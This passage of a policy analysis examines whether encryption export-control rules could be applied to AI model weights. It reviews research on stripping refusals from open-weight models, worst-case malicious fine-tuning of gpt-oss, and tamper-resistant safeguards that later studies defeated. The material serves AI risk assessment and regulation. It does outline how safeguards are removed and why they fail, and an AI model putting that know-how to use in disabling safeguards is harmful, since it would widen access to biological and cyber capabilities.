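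The Bureau of Industry and Security (2010) came closest to a finding of low risk when it stopped requiring a review before export for most mass-market encryption. It said these products were of "lesser national security concern". But it was comparing them with other encryption products, and it repeated in the same document that people abroad could use encryption to conceal hostile or criminal activities. The judgment also came eight years after the main release, so it can't have been the reason for that release.

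Ubiquity therefore did not make mass-market encryption harmless. If a product is already everywhere, refusing to export one more copy achieves little, because the buyer will get it elsewhere. That is a good reason to drop a burdensome control, as this one was, but it doesn't show what the buyer will do with the product. A smuggler's messages are just as hard to read when the phone that encrypts them is the most popular model in the world. Ubiquity probably made the harm worse. By the committee's reasoning, encryption that everyone used without thinking about it threatened intelligence gathering much more than obscure programs that only a few enthusiasts installed.

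The Cryptography Note tests how the seller offers a product, not how widespread the product is, so a new device with no equivalent could in principle qualify on its first day on sale. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Mass market*, American officials consider the quantity sold, but only alongside the price, the typical customer, the skill needed to use the product and other factors.

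### What governments kept under control

American officials reviewed even encryption products that anyone could buy. Under the 2002 rule, a company that wanted mass-market treatment for a product with a key longer than 64 bits had to submit its technical specifications and wait 30 days, although it could ship to the European Union and eight other countries immediately. The Bureau of Export Administration had said in 2000 that such reviews were meant to classify products, not to delay or deny sales. The National Research Council, however, had wanted companies to hand over full technical details, including source code if necessary, partly so that intelligence agencies could study exported products more cheaply.

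For most mass-market products, the 2010 rule replaced the wait with a company registration and an annual report. Chips, other components and software development kits still need a formal classification before they can get mass-market treatment, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

The Bureau of Industry and Security excludes other products, such as network infrastructure and digital forensics tools, from mass-market treatment however their makers sell them. Whether network equipment qualifies depends on what it does and on what scale. In 2000 high-end routers and switches could not qualify as retail products, but under the Bureau's 2002 rule, equipment for private networks did qualify if it encrypted no more than 10 megabits per second or supported no more than 100 encrypted connections at a time. A large router and a small one can run the same algorithm, so the strength of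 the encryption doesn't explain the difference in treatment.

Forensics tools and products that can attack or disrupt networks fall under the encryption entries because they contain encryption, but officials singled them out for their other abilities. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in 2010 that it was keeping the 30-day review, for national security reasons, for tools that profile the behaviour of people on a network or gather evidence of intrusions to the standard that law enforcement needs. It was stricter about products that can attack or disrupt networks, which require a licence for sale to a foreign government unless the country is on a list made up mainly of close allies.

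A government can therefore release a general class of product but still hold back particular functions, without showing that those functions are rare. Anyone who cites the encryption release as a precedent for AI models must accept these exceptions too.

Function-based limits have weaknesses, though. Somebody has to describe each function precisely enough for an exporter to recognise it, and numerical thresholds go out of date. Many home internet connections are now faster than 10 megabits per second, the most that counted as low-end in 2002. The limits also mainly constrain companies that sell products, because published encryption source code has a separate exemption, apparently whatever the code is for.

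## What happens if the encryption condition is applied to model weights?

The Cryptography Note releases a product from control only if the user cannot easily change its "cryptographic functionality". Anyone drafting the same condition for AI models would have to replace that phrase, and could refer instead to the model's abilities or to the safeguards its developer added.

### Two ways to write the condition

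- **Abilities reading:** "The user cannot easily change what the model can do."
- **Safeguards reading:** "The user cannot easily remove or disable the model's safeguards."

The abilities reading is closer to the Note's condition, which is about changes to encryption, the capability that governments control. A drafter could keep most of the British guidance on which changes matter. Switching a model between fast and slow modes would pass because it resembles choosing from a preset list of algorithms, but fine-tuning on new data would fail because it resembles adding an algorithm.

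Under the guidance, products that let users pass the encryption work to an outside device also normally fail. The nearest equivalent in AI is a model that users can connect to other software, such as a program that lets it run code. Many ordinary uses of AI depend on such connections. Under a strict version of the abilities reading, even closed models would fail, although nobody outside the company has access to their weights. A drafter would probably have to limit the condition to changes in the weights.

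The safeguards reading is the modifiability criterion written as a legal condition. It responds to a common worry about open weights. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in July 2026 that it is "very difficult to apply guardrails to them or monitor their usage" (quoted in eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests*). But this reading is closer to the American key-recovery rule of 1996 than to the Note, which allows an off switch.

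Both readings also require a definition of "easily". Hardly any members of the public could fine-tune a large model, but one skilled person can alter it and post the result, and everyone else only has to download it. An official who considered only what a typical user could do alone would therefore greatly underestimate how many people will end up with an altered copy.

### Five models under both readings

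The table shows the result of applying each reading by itself, without any other entry on the control list to narrow it. The abilities reading is assumed to cover only changes to the weights. A "base model" is one that its developer has trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests.

| Model | Abilities reading | Safeguards reading | Result that would fit the danger |
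|---|---|---|---|
| Small harmless open model, such as a translation model that runs on a laptop | Control | Control, if it has refusals that users can remove | Release |
| Highly capable open model with refusal training, such as GLM-5.3 | Control | Control | Control |
| Capable open base model that never had safeguards | Control | Release, because there is nothing to remove | Control |
| Open model trained without hazardous data | Control, because users can add the data | Unclear | Depends on what it can do after retraining |
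| Capable model sealed inside a device | Release, while the seal holds | Release, while the seal holds | Control, if users can still draw out dangerous abilities |

Both readings give the right result for GLM-5.3, but for a reason that applies equally to the translation model.

### Harmless models that would need a licence

Anyone who has a model's weights can change them, so almost every open-weight model would need a licence under the abilities reading. Under the safeguards reading, a harmless model would be exempt only if its developer had never added refusals. A developer who had made a translation model decline abusive requests would therefore be worse off than one who hadn't.

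Such a rule would affect many models. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* puts the number built on Meta's Llama series alone at 100,000 or more. Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", even though the company he heads sells access to closed ones. *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), a commentary on his post by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists analysing sensitive data and authorised security testing among the professional uses of open models. It recommends that regulation focus on capability, risk and enforceable controls rather than on openness alone.

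Supporters of the condition can reply that a harmless model may not stay harmless. Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, gives the example of a model that recognises harmless flying objects, which an engineer could retrain to recognise incoming missiles. But someone with the right data and computers could also train a missile recogniser from scratch, so the added risk depends on how much work the released model saves them. For a small image recogniser, that is probably not much. Cremean also uses the example of ammonium nitrate, which is found in both fertiliser and bombs, to argue that an adversary's ability to turn a product into a weapon does not automatically justify strict export controls, because regulators also have to weigh the product's commercial value and the likelihood of misuse.

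Because nearly every open-weight model fails this test, it also can't be used to rank them. Suppose an export office receives twenty models and has time to examine only three closely. Learning that users can alter all twenty does not help it choose which three. The office could instead rank the models by how much time and money it takes to remove their safeguards. But that ranking would ignore what the models can do once the safeguards are gone, so a poetry chatbot with weak refusals would look more worrying than a hacking model with strong ones.

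Another of the Note's conditions, that an ordinary buyer can install the product without substantial help, might sort models better. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, points out that some open-weight models need specialised hardware while others run on a personal device. A model that needs a rack of specialised chips would probably fail the condition, and one that runs on a laptop would pass. Since larger models tend to be more capable, this would track danger to some extent, but the test would still be crude because a small model can have a dangerous speciality.

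A drafter could avoid most of these mistakes by copying the structure of the encryption rule as well as its condition. The control list would first need an entry for models with specified dangerous abilities, and the condition on changes would then determine which of those models are released from control. The translation model would never be on the list. But nearly every open-weight model that met the entry would fail the condition, so the entry alone would almost always determine whether an open-weight model is controlled. The condition would mainly affect models that users can't download in usable form.

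### Dangerous models that would not need one

Under the safeguards reading, a base model literally satisfies the condition because it has no safeguards to remove. A developer whose finished model failed the condition could therefore avoid control by releasing the version from before refusal training, although that version would be no safer.

The drafter could respond by requiring safeguards: "The model has safeguards that the user cannot easily remove or disable." The capable base model would then fail the condition, but so would a harmless base model that doesn't need safeguards. A further amendment could require safeguards only for models that would be dangerous without them. To apply that version, officials would have to find out what each model can do without safeguards, which means using the capability criterion.

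The safeguards reading is harder to apply to a model whose developer left hazardous material, such as papers on dangerous viruses, out of the training data. A user might restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on the missing papers, and the drafter would have to decide whether that counts as removing a safeguard. Experiments would have to establish how much effort this takes. But even if it takes a great deal, officials could make a serious mistake by releasing the model from control on that basis, because leaving out virology does not stop a model from building cyberattacks.

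Any safeguard that seems hard to break creates a similar risk. Officials would release the model because a testing team had failed to break the safeguard, but someone with a better method might break it a month later, when the weights were already public. Under the safeguards reading, officials need not have measured what the model could do without the safeguard, so they might not know how much harm to expect.

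Under both readings, a capable model is exempt from control if it is sealed inside a device, such as a robot whose maker has encrypted the weights and locked them in a chip. This is the closest AI equivalent to a smartphone under the Cryptography Note. The robot's owner can't fine-tune the model but may still get past its refusals with a jailbreak prompt. If the robot works offline, its maker can't see such prompts or respond to them. The sealed model could therefore be more dangerous than the same model on a company's website, even though both satisfy the condition equally well.

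The seal could also break, and if one owner extracted the weights from one robot, anybody could have them. Phone owners have long used "jailbreaking" or "rooting" tools to remove a manufacturer's restrictions. The Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's list, which follows the Wassenaar wording, expressly excludes tools limited to that purpose from its entry on products that extract data from locked devices. The encryption list's rule on cryptographic activation is more cautious than either reading, because it treats a locked function as present unless the lock is secure.

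American officials have already restricted models whose weights users could not alter. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic ran both models on a hosted service and couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled them for every customer, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). Under either reading of the condition, both models could have been exported without a licence.

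### Why published weights might never reach the condition

An American exporter must first establish whether the export regulations apply to an item, then look for it on the control list, and then check whether a note releases it. The condition on changes would be in such a note. An exporter of openly posted weights would probably never reach that step, because the exclusion for published material puts the weights outside the regulations.

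Encryption software has its own exception to the exclusion, but the eCFR text of August 2026 has none for model weights. Without one, a condition on changes would apply to weights that a company sells privately or ships inside a product, but not to the openly posted weights it was meant to cover.

In early 2025, American regulators wrote export controls on the weights of the most advanced models but exempted published weights. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that every open-weight model qualifies for this exemption automatically and that the rule's exemptions made it largely symbolic. *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, is more cautious, expecting many open-weight models to qualify, depending on their licences.

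WilmerHale's version fits the regulation better, because the exclusion covers only items that people may pass on without restriction. A developer whose licence forbids users from sharing the weights might therefore lose the exclusion and face more regulation than one who lets everyone share them.

The exceptions for encryption and firearm files show that the law can keep published material under export control. Regulators could add model weights to those exceptions. They could also copy the procedure that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses for free encryption apps, which leave control only after classification. For weights, the review would have to come before the first posting to be useful. Cremean considers it impossible to apply export controls to open-source models because anyone can already get them, and that may be true of models already online.

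An exception of this kind might not survive in court. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) finds it unclear whether weights count as speech, but wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections anyway. A rule that required a licence for almost every open-weight model would probably be harder to defend than one aimed at a few models shown to be dangerous.

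### A regulator can clear only what will stay the same

The best defence of the encryption analogy starts from the likely purpose of the Note's condition, which is to keep a cleared product the same as the one officials assessed. This defence doesn't depend on safeguards. Open weights may be changed within a day, while an encrypted phone will probably still have the same cryptography a year later.

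Current American practice supports this account. In *Supplement No. 6 to Part 742*, a technical questionnaire for companies seeking a formal classification, BIS still asks how the product's design prevents users from modifying its encryption. Under BIS's *Encryption FAQs* (2017), a company can issue a patch or rename the product without a new classification, as long as the cryptographic functionality stays the same. A reseller can also rely on the manufacturer's classification, presumably because it is exporting the same product.

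This argument covers a danger that the safeguards reading leaves out. A user can retrain a model to do something its developer never tested, as with Cremean's missile recogniser, even if the model had no safeguard against that use. The developer's test results describe the model it posted, but people may soon be using thousands of modified versions.

Even for encryption, BIS doesn't check that every product will stay the same. It does not require the questionnaire for the less sensitive products that companies may classify themselves. It evidently accepts some uncertainty when it thinks a mistake would do little harm.

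The argument supports reviewing the altered model. Before release, this means testing the most dangerous version that a competent user could plausibly make, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss. After release, a government could require anyone who substantially alters a model to classify the new version before exporting it. The test before release is more important, because the classification rule would mostly affect companies, and criminals who fine-tune a model are unlikely to comply.

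No export office could review 100,000 versions of Llama one by one, but the encryption list contains a possible way to sort them. The Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's text exempts certain phones customised for a particular civil industry. The original phone must qualify under the Cryptography Note, and the customisation must not affect its encryption, which has to follow published or commercial standards. Similarly, a hospital's version of a cleared model could keep the original's clearance if fine-tuning had left its dangerous abilities unchanged. This would be harder to prove than it is for a phone, because fine-tuning can have unintended effects. A phone company can show from its design documents that it left the encryption alone, but the hospital would have to test its model.

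None of this justifies banning models merely because users can alter them. A regulator who doesn't know what a model might become can get some of that information by testing altered versions. If skilled testers try hard to make a model dangerous and fall far short, the fact that users can alter it matters much less. The encryption rules don't ban alterable products either, and they leave most published source code uncontrolled.

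In the current debate, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, also favours review over a ban on open-weight models as a category. He wants safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Critics have accused Anthropic of trying to protect its closed-model business, which he denies. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies had signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight AI.

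Just Security's article, which opposes export controls on open models, also recommends assessing each model's risks, with independent oversight. It suggests that the riskiest models, such as those that could help design biological weapons, might be available only to vetted researchers. Public access would then depend on what a model can do, so a harmless model would stay available even if it were easy to alter.

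Any such review needs a margin for error, because people will find better ways to alter a model after its release and nobody can withdraw the weights. The size of the margin should depend on whether fine-tuning mainly uncovers abilities the model already has or teaches it new ones.

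## Does removing a safeguard expose ability that was already there?

Removing refusals mostly exposes knowledge that a model gained in its original training. But fine-tuning can do more than remove refusals, and some of the danger in an altered model may come from data or tools that its developer did not supply.

### Three effects of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can make a model more dangerous in three ways, and a single training run can combine them:

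- **Uncovering an ability that refusals hid.** The model could already answer a harmful request but declined, and the training stops it from declining.
- **Drawing out an ability that ordinary prompting missed.** A model may know enough about software flaws to exploit one but mishandle its tools or stop too early, until practice corrects those habits.
- **Teaching a new ability.** Cremean's harmless object recogniser can't identify missiles until an engineer trains it on pictures of them.

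A tester can check whether removing a safeguard exposed existing ability by measuring knowledge and compliance separately. Models seldom refuse harmless questions, so the tester can ask harmless questions that draw on the same knowledge as the harmful ones, before and after removing the refusals. If the score stays the same but the model starts complying with harmful requests, it already had the knowledge. Testers can also look inside the model. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, describes "probing", which can find dangerous knowledge in the hidden layers of biology models.

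It can be hard to tell whether training drew out an ability the model already had or taught it a new one. If the original model shows the ability when given better prompts, more attempts or better software, it didn't need training to learn it. A model that acquires a skill after very little training probably had most of it already, though a capable model may also learn new skills quickly.

The cleanest test of whether fine-tuning teaches a model new abilities starts with a model that never saw the relevant material. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned genetic-sequence models whose training data had excluded viruses. Anything such a model learns about viruses must come from the fine-tuning data, or from combining that data with general biology.

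### How much refusals hide

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, measured knowledge and compliance separately. They define the "safety gap" as the difference in effective dangerous capability between a model as released and the same model with its safeguards removed. They estimate effective dangerous capability by multiplying the share of harmful requests the model complies with by the share of questions it answers correctly on a test of related knowledge.

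They tested five sizes of Meta's Llama 3 and five of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion weights. The knowledge test had nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, most of them harmless in themselves. To test compliance, they used more than 1,100 open-ended requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. They read the model's answer to each knowledge question from the probabilities it assigned to the four options, so they got an answer even when the model would have written a refusal.

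Refusal training on these open-weight models took few resources to undo. The original Llama models typically complied with less than 5% of the biology requests, and the altered versions complied with up to 95%. The alteration barely changed the models' knowledge scores. Those scores varied with model size, from about 55% of biology questions correct for the smallest Llama to about 85% for the largest.

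The gap therefore grows with scale. Suppose that removing safeguards raises compliance from 5% to 95% in both the smallest and the largest model. The smallest model's effective dangerous capability would rise from about 0.03 to 0.52, and the largest model's from about 0.04 to 0.81. The compliance figures are simplified, but they show that the gap grows because the larger model knows more, not because it loses more refusals. Most of the original Llama models scored below 0.05 whatever their size, so someone who tested only the released versions would have missed the difference.

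One of the team's two methods of removing safeguards involved no training, so it could not have taught the models anything. It barely changed the quality of their answers to harmless trivia questions. Fine-tuning, the other method, typically lowered that quality by 10 to 30 percentage points, though by less in larger models. An attacker who removes refusals can therefore end up with a slightly worse model that still has the knowledge.

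The study probably exaggerates how useful the altered models would be to an attacker. Guessing would score 25% on a four-option test, and a model that picks the right option can't necessarily guide someone through laboratory work. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure would be too high if models are worse at dangerous questions than at the harmless ones in the test. They also studied only two families of models, neither of which had safeguards designed to resist fine-tuning. They did not try to make the models better at biology or hacking, so their results show how much ability refusals hid, but not how much an attacker could add.

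### OpenAI's attempt to build a worst-case gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tried to add dangerous ability to it. Developers had often estimated the risk of an open-weight release by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected that determined attackers need not use the model as released. They therefore used "malicious fine-tuning" to make gpt-oss-120b as capable as they could in biology and, separately, in hacking. They assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills and more than a million dollars to spend on computing, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch.

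The researchers first removed the model's refusals, with little effect on its general abilities. They then trained it further in each field, with access to a web browser. They compared it with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" danger threshold. In biology, they also compared it with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
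|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on the stages of creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference |
| Practical biological knowledge that is hard to find in print | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Better than all three |
| Professional-level hacking contests | Worse | Not compared |
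| Attacks on simulated networks | Both failed without hints | Not compared |

The long-form biology questions are the clearest case of removing a safeguard and exposing ability that was already there. The released gpt-oss scored zero on them because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the human experts' approximate score of 20%. The released model seldom refused questions about debugging laboratory protocols, however, and the fine-tuned version remained below the experts on these even after training on material made for this purpose. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the model no longer refusing and to its use of the browser, but some of it to greater skill in biology.

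The original model never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of the tests were "capture the flag" challenges, where contestants break into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden string of text. Training on 264 easier challenges produced only a slight gain on the professional ones, within the margin of error. Access to a browser rarely helped either. Most of the model's failures had little to do with cybersecurity. It lost time to slow commands, had trouble using its tools, and abandoned promising approaches too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively for this kind of work, so the team was not surprised that a little more training had such a small effect.

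An attacker might still get better results by running the model many times. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would solve 75% of the professional challenges given 367 attempts at each. That many attempts may be practical for someone searching public code for flaws on a private machine, but hundreds of failed attempts against a live system would probably attract attention.

OpenAI's researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open-weight models but would not substantially advance them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and found that even the fine-tuned model did not reach the High threshold in biology or cybersecurity.

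A better attack might have gone further than the simulated one, which used fairly little training data and simple tools, and did not put back the hazardous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out before the original training. The comparison with other open-weight models, however, overstates the relative ability of OpenAI's model, because Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned only that model and so underestimated what an attacker could make of the others.

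### What changed in 2026

Thinking Machines, an American AI company, ran a similar test before releasing its Inkling models. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests and ran them through its tests of weapons knowledge and hacking. Removing the refusals did not reveal substantially greater capability, and the altered models remained comparable to existing open-weight ones.

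This result is compatible with the large safety gap that Dombrowski and colleagues found. Their measure falls whenever a model refuses, so it rises sharply once the refusals are gone. If Thinking Machines' tests seldom triggered refusals, removing them would barely change the scores, because the original model already showed most of its ability. Either way, the company does not treat refusals as a durable safeguard. It says it trained its models to comply but did not train them to be better at biology or hacking, so its test is narrower than OpenAI's.

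Refusals sometimes have little effect on a model's score on a scientific test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from Reflection, another American company, covers an open-weight model that refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests in the company's own safety evaluation. On a test of advanced biology problems, the model refused only 4.9% of the questions. Leaving those out raised its accuracy from 37.9% to 39.8%, although they may have been easier or harder than the rest. Much of the knowledge that worries biosecurity experts is also useful in ordinary research, so someone who asks for it as a researcher would may not need to remove any safeguard.

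Practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens is now common in open-weight models. Reflection compared 13 of these models, including gpt-oss-120b, on questions that test it. They scored between 48% and 61%, and 31% is above the median for human experts answering questions in their own fields.

Some models have few refusals to remove. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot AI posted its weights, for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations.

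To compare abilities fairly, the agencies tested American closed models with their system-level safeguards turned off. On 41 tasks involving the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, the strongest of the comparison models ran code of their choice on 20 on average, and K3 on none. Neither side's safeguards were blocking these attacks, so the difference was one of capability. Still, K3 completed a simulated network attack less than a year after Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss could not complete any of their simulated attacks without hints. The simulations were different, so the two results don't measure the rate of progress precisely, but a reassuring result for a 2025 model is clearly weak evidence about its successors.

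Z.ai, the company behind GLM-5.3, has also endorsed tests of altered models. In November 2026, Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) for developers of the most capable open-weight models. Under the framework, worst-case fine-tuning is a necessary part of testing such models.

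### When fine-tuning adds something new

It is therefore roughly right that fine-tuning "only exposes" capability when the capability is knowledge from the original training. Attempts to make models forget dangerous material point the same way. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, cite research in which a little fine-tuning reversed "unlearning", which suggests that the knowledge was suppressed but still present. (Filtering the material out before training may be more robust.)

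The claim that removing a safeguard exposes existing ability fails when an attacker supplies something that was not in the weights. Some of the fine-tuned gpt-oss model's success in biology depended on a web browser. The information was online, and the weights provided the ability to search for and use it. Wallace and colleagues also gave the model new biology data and attribute part of its improvement to increased biological capability.

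How much an attacker can teach a model probably varies by field. Thinking Machines argues that much biological knowledge consists of specific findings, such as which conditions make an experiment work, and that models learn these from particular documents instead of deducing them. If a model lacks such a finding, a user can supply it. Hacking seems to depend more on general skill at programming and at carrying out long tasks. Customers pay for those skills, so a developer can't easily leave them out, but an attacker can't easily add them to a weak model either. The gpt-oss results fit this account, since the model's general competence was the main limit on its hacking. Thinking Machines calls its idea a hypothesis and accepts that a capable model might use general reasoning to work out what its developer withheld.

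When a user does teach a model something dangerous, the released weights provide only general competence, and the data comes from the user. Another model of similar competence might have worked just as well.

The best remaining argument for paying attention to modifiability itself is that further training can teach a model new abilities. A company that keeps its weights private can decide whether customers may fine-tune the model. Thinking Machines, which sells a service that lets customers train models on its computers, points out that the provider of such a service can monitor what customers do and revoke their access. Nobody has that power over open weights, so tests before release should measure what the model can do with added data and tools. However, the gpt-oss study is evidence that some models do not become dangerous even after expensive further training.

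### Arguing from inability and arguing from restraint

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Safety cases for AI models often rely on one of two arguments. An **inability argument** is that the model could not cause a given harm even if a competent person tried to make it do so. A **restraint argument** is that the model has the ability to cause the harm, but its safeguards will keep people from using that ability.

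The Second Key Update similarly distinguishes between preventing a harmful capability from arising and training a model to refuse when it already has dangerous knowledge. *Guardrails Under Test*, a Combating Terrorism Center commentary on terrorist misuse, makes the same distinction. It describes a model's capability as the upper limit on the help it could give, and says its guardrails determine how much of that help it shares.

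OpenAI conceded that attackers could remove gpt-oss's refusals, but tried to show that the model would still not be capable enough to cross the company's danger threshold. Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview depended on restraint rather than inability.

Open release weakens the argument that a model is safe because it is restrained, since filters, monitoring and access limits stay with the host. In *CyberDualEval* (2026), a cybersecurity evaluation, filters and automatic switches to a different model accounted for 5,586 of the 5,614 refusals recorded for closed models, or 99.5%. The models themselves explicitly refused only 28 times. They might have refused more often without the filters, because a filter that stops a request early gives the model no chance to refuse. A closed model's good record under these conditions is therefore almost no evidence of how its weights would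 behave on someone else's computer.

The refusals that remain in the weights then have to withstand everyone who downloads them. Suppose that 500 people try to remove a model's refusals and publish the result, and that each independently has a 1% chance of success. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%. One success defeats the restraint argument for good, because the developer can't repair copies already downloaded.

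Inability arguments are also harder to make for open weights, because they have to cover what other people might add, including tools that don't exist yet. But they are likely to fail more gradually than arguments that rely on refusals. Better tools may bring a weak model closer to a dangerous threshold over months or years, and a developer can allow for that by leaving a safety margin. When someone strips the refusals from a model that already has a dangerous ability, almost all of that ability becomes available at once.

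### People who never remove the refusals

Refusals by open-weight models still prevent some misuse. Bengio and colleagues note in their 2026 report that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards, although motivated attackers remain a concern. Someone who asks on impulse for help with a crime may give up when the model refuses. Tse and colleagues add that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the risk from altering them comes mainly from well-resourced groups.

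Many people also use open-weight models through a hosting company, which can add its own filters. In *CyberDualEval*, all ten refusals recorded for the open-weight model MiMo V2.6 Pro came from its host's content filter. A host's filter works as long as the user stays with that host.

Making refusals hard to remove protects against unskilled people only if nobody shares an altered copy, and the Second Key Update reports that people have already fine-tuned numerous open-weight models to disable their safeguards. If such a copy runs on a laptop, a novice faces few other obstacles. A very large model is harder to use, because the novice would need expensive hardware or a host willing to run the altered copy without filters. Refusals are therefore more useful against casual misuse than against the organised, well-funded groups that export controls are mainly meant to stop.

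## Can safeguards be made hard enough to remove?

Refusal training is easy to undo, but researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning. The modifiability criterion is useful for open-weight models only if some of these safeguards work.

Developers have two main options. They can train a finished model so that later training doesn't restore a dangerous ability, or leave hazardous material out of the training data so that the model never gains the ability. Researchers usually measure tamper resistance by counting the fine-tuning steps a safeguard withstands. Each step adjusts the model's weights slightly, using a small batch of text.

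### Training a model against simulated attackers

Tampering Attack Resistance, or TAR, rehearses the attack before release. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, start with a conventional safeguard that scrambles the way a model internally represents hazardous text. They then repeat the following cycle 750 times:

1. Fine-tune the model on hazardous text for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
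2. Measure how much the attacked version has relearned.
3. Go back to the weights from before the attack and adjust them so that the same attack would have taught the model less. At the same time, penalise changes to the way it handles harmless text.

The measure used in the second step was crucial. When the researchers rewarded the model for making the attacked version's predictions wrong, it learned to disrupt only the first few steps of an attack, and the attacker soon recovered. When they instead rewarded it for making those predictions as uncertain as possible, it eventually learned to disrupt the whole simulated attack.

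"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" tested TAR on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using multiple-choice questions as a proxy for weapons knowledge. Guessing scores 25%. The undefended model answered 70.5% of the biology questions correctly. With TAR it scored 28.1%, and after 26 different fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long, it averaged 35.2%. Models with earlier safeguards returned to more than 60% after the same attacks.

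This resistance lowered the model's accuracy on general knowledge in other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points across the biology, chemistry and cybersecurity versions. TAR was also much less effective at preserving refusals than at restricting knowledge. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against a model whose refusals TAR had reinforced, and 72.5% of the time against one with ordinary refusal training.

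### What other researchers found

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested TAR in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, using the TAR developers' own code and published model. Fine-tuning involves some randomness, so they ran each of three attacks five times. The developers had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and the third partly succeeded. In the new tests, the best run of every attack raised the model's biology score above 60%, close to its score before TAR. An attacker could therefore have defeated the safeguard by running the same attack several times.

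Small changes to the training settings made the attacks succeed more consistently. Qi and colleagues traced much of TAR's apparent strength to instability in the first few steps of fine-tuning, which an attacker could avoid. They also raised an earlier TAR model's score from about 25% to more than 45% without fine-tuning, by slightly changing the question format. The developers' updated model no longer had this weakness but had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

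The way TAR's developers reported their results also made it look stronger. In the version of the paper that Qi and colleagues examined, the main figure was an average over 28 attacks. Twenty of these were variations on the same approach with the same data, and only two used a common type of fine-tuning that largely broke the safeguard, so the average gave those two little weight. A real attacker would choose the method that works, so a regulator learns more from the worst result than from the average.

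In that version of the paper, Tamirisa and colleagues claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps. Their abstract for the 2025 conference version claims "hundreds of steps".

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) describes TAR's history as typical of the field. Developers often report that their safeguards withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other teams attack the same kinds of safeguard, even the best last only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Methods that survive longer tend to seriously damage a model's general knowledge and fluency.

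Qi and colleagues think such safeguards can still be useful, because one that survives ordinary fine-tuning would keep well-meaning users from removing it by accident, even if it could not stop an attacker. But they want developers to specify which attacks a safeguard should resist, as the makers of burglar-resistant safes do. A TL-15 rating, for example, means a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes.

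A regulator could define "not easily removed" in a similar way, by specifying the attacker's budget, data and time. But the rating would be less reassuring for a model than for a safe, because one successful attacker can share the altered model. New attacks also take little effort to try. Qi and colleagues overturned the published results with only a few extra runs.

### Leaving hazardous material out of the training data

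The second option has a better record. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They trained one on an unfiltered collection of text and the others on versions with most of the material related to biological threats removed.

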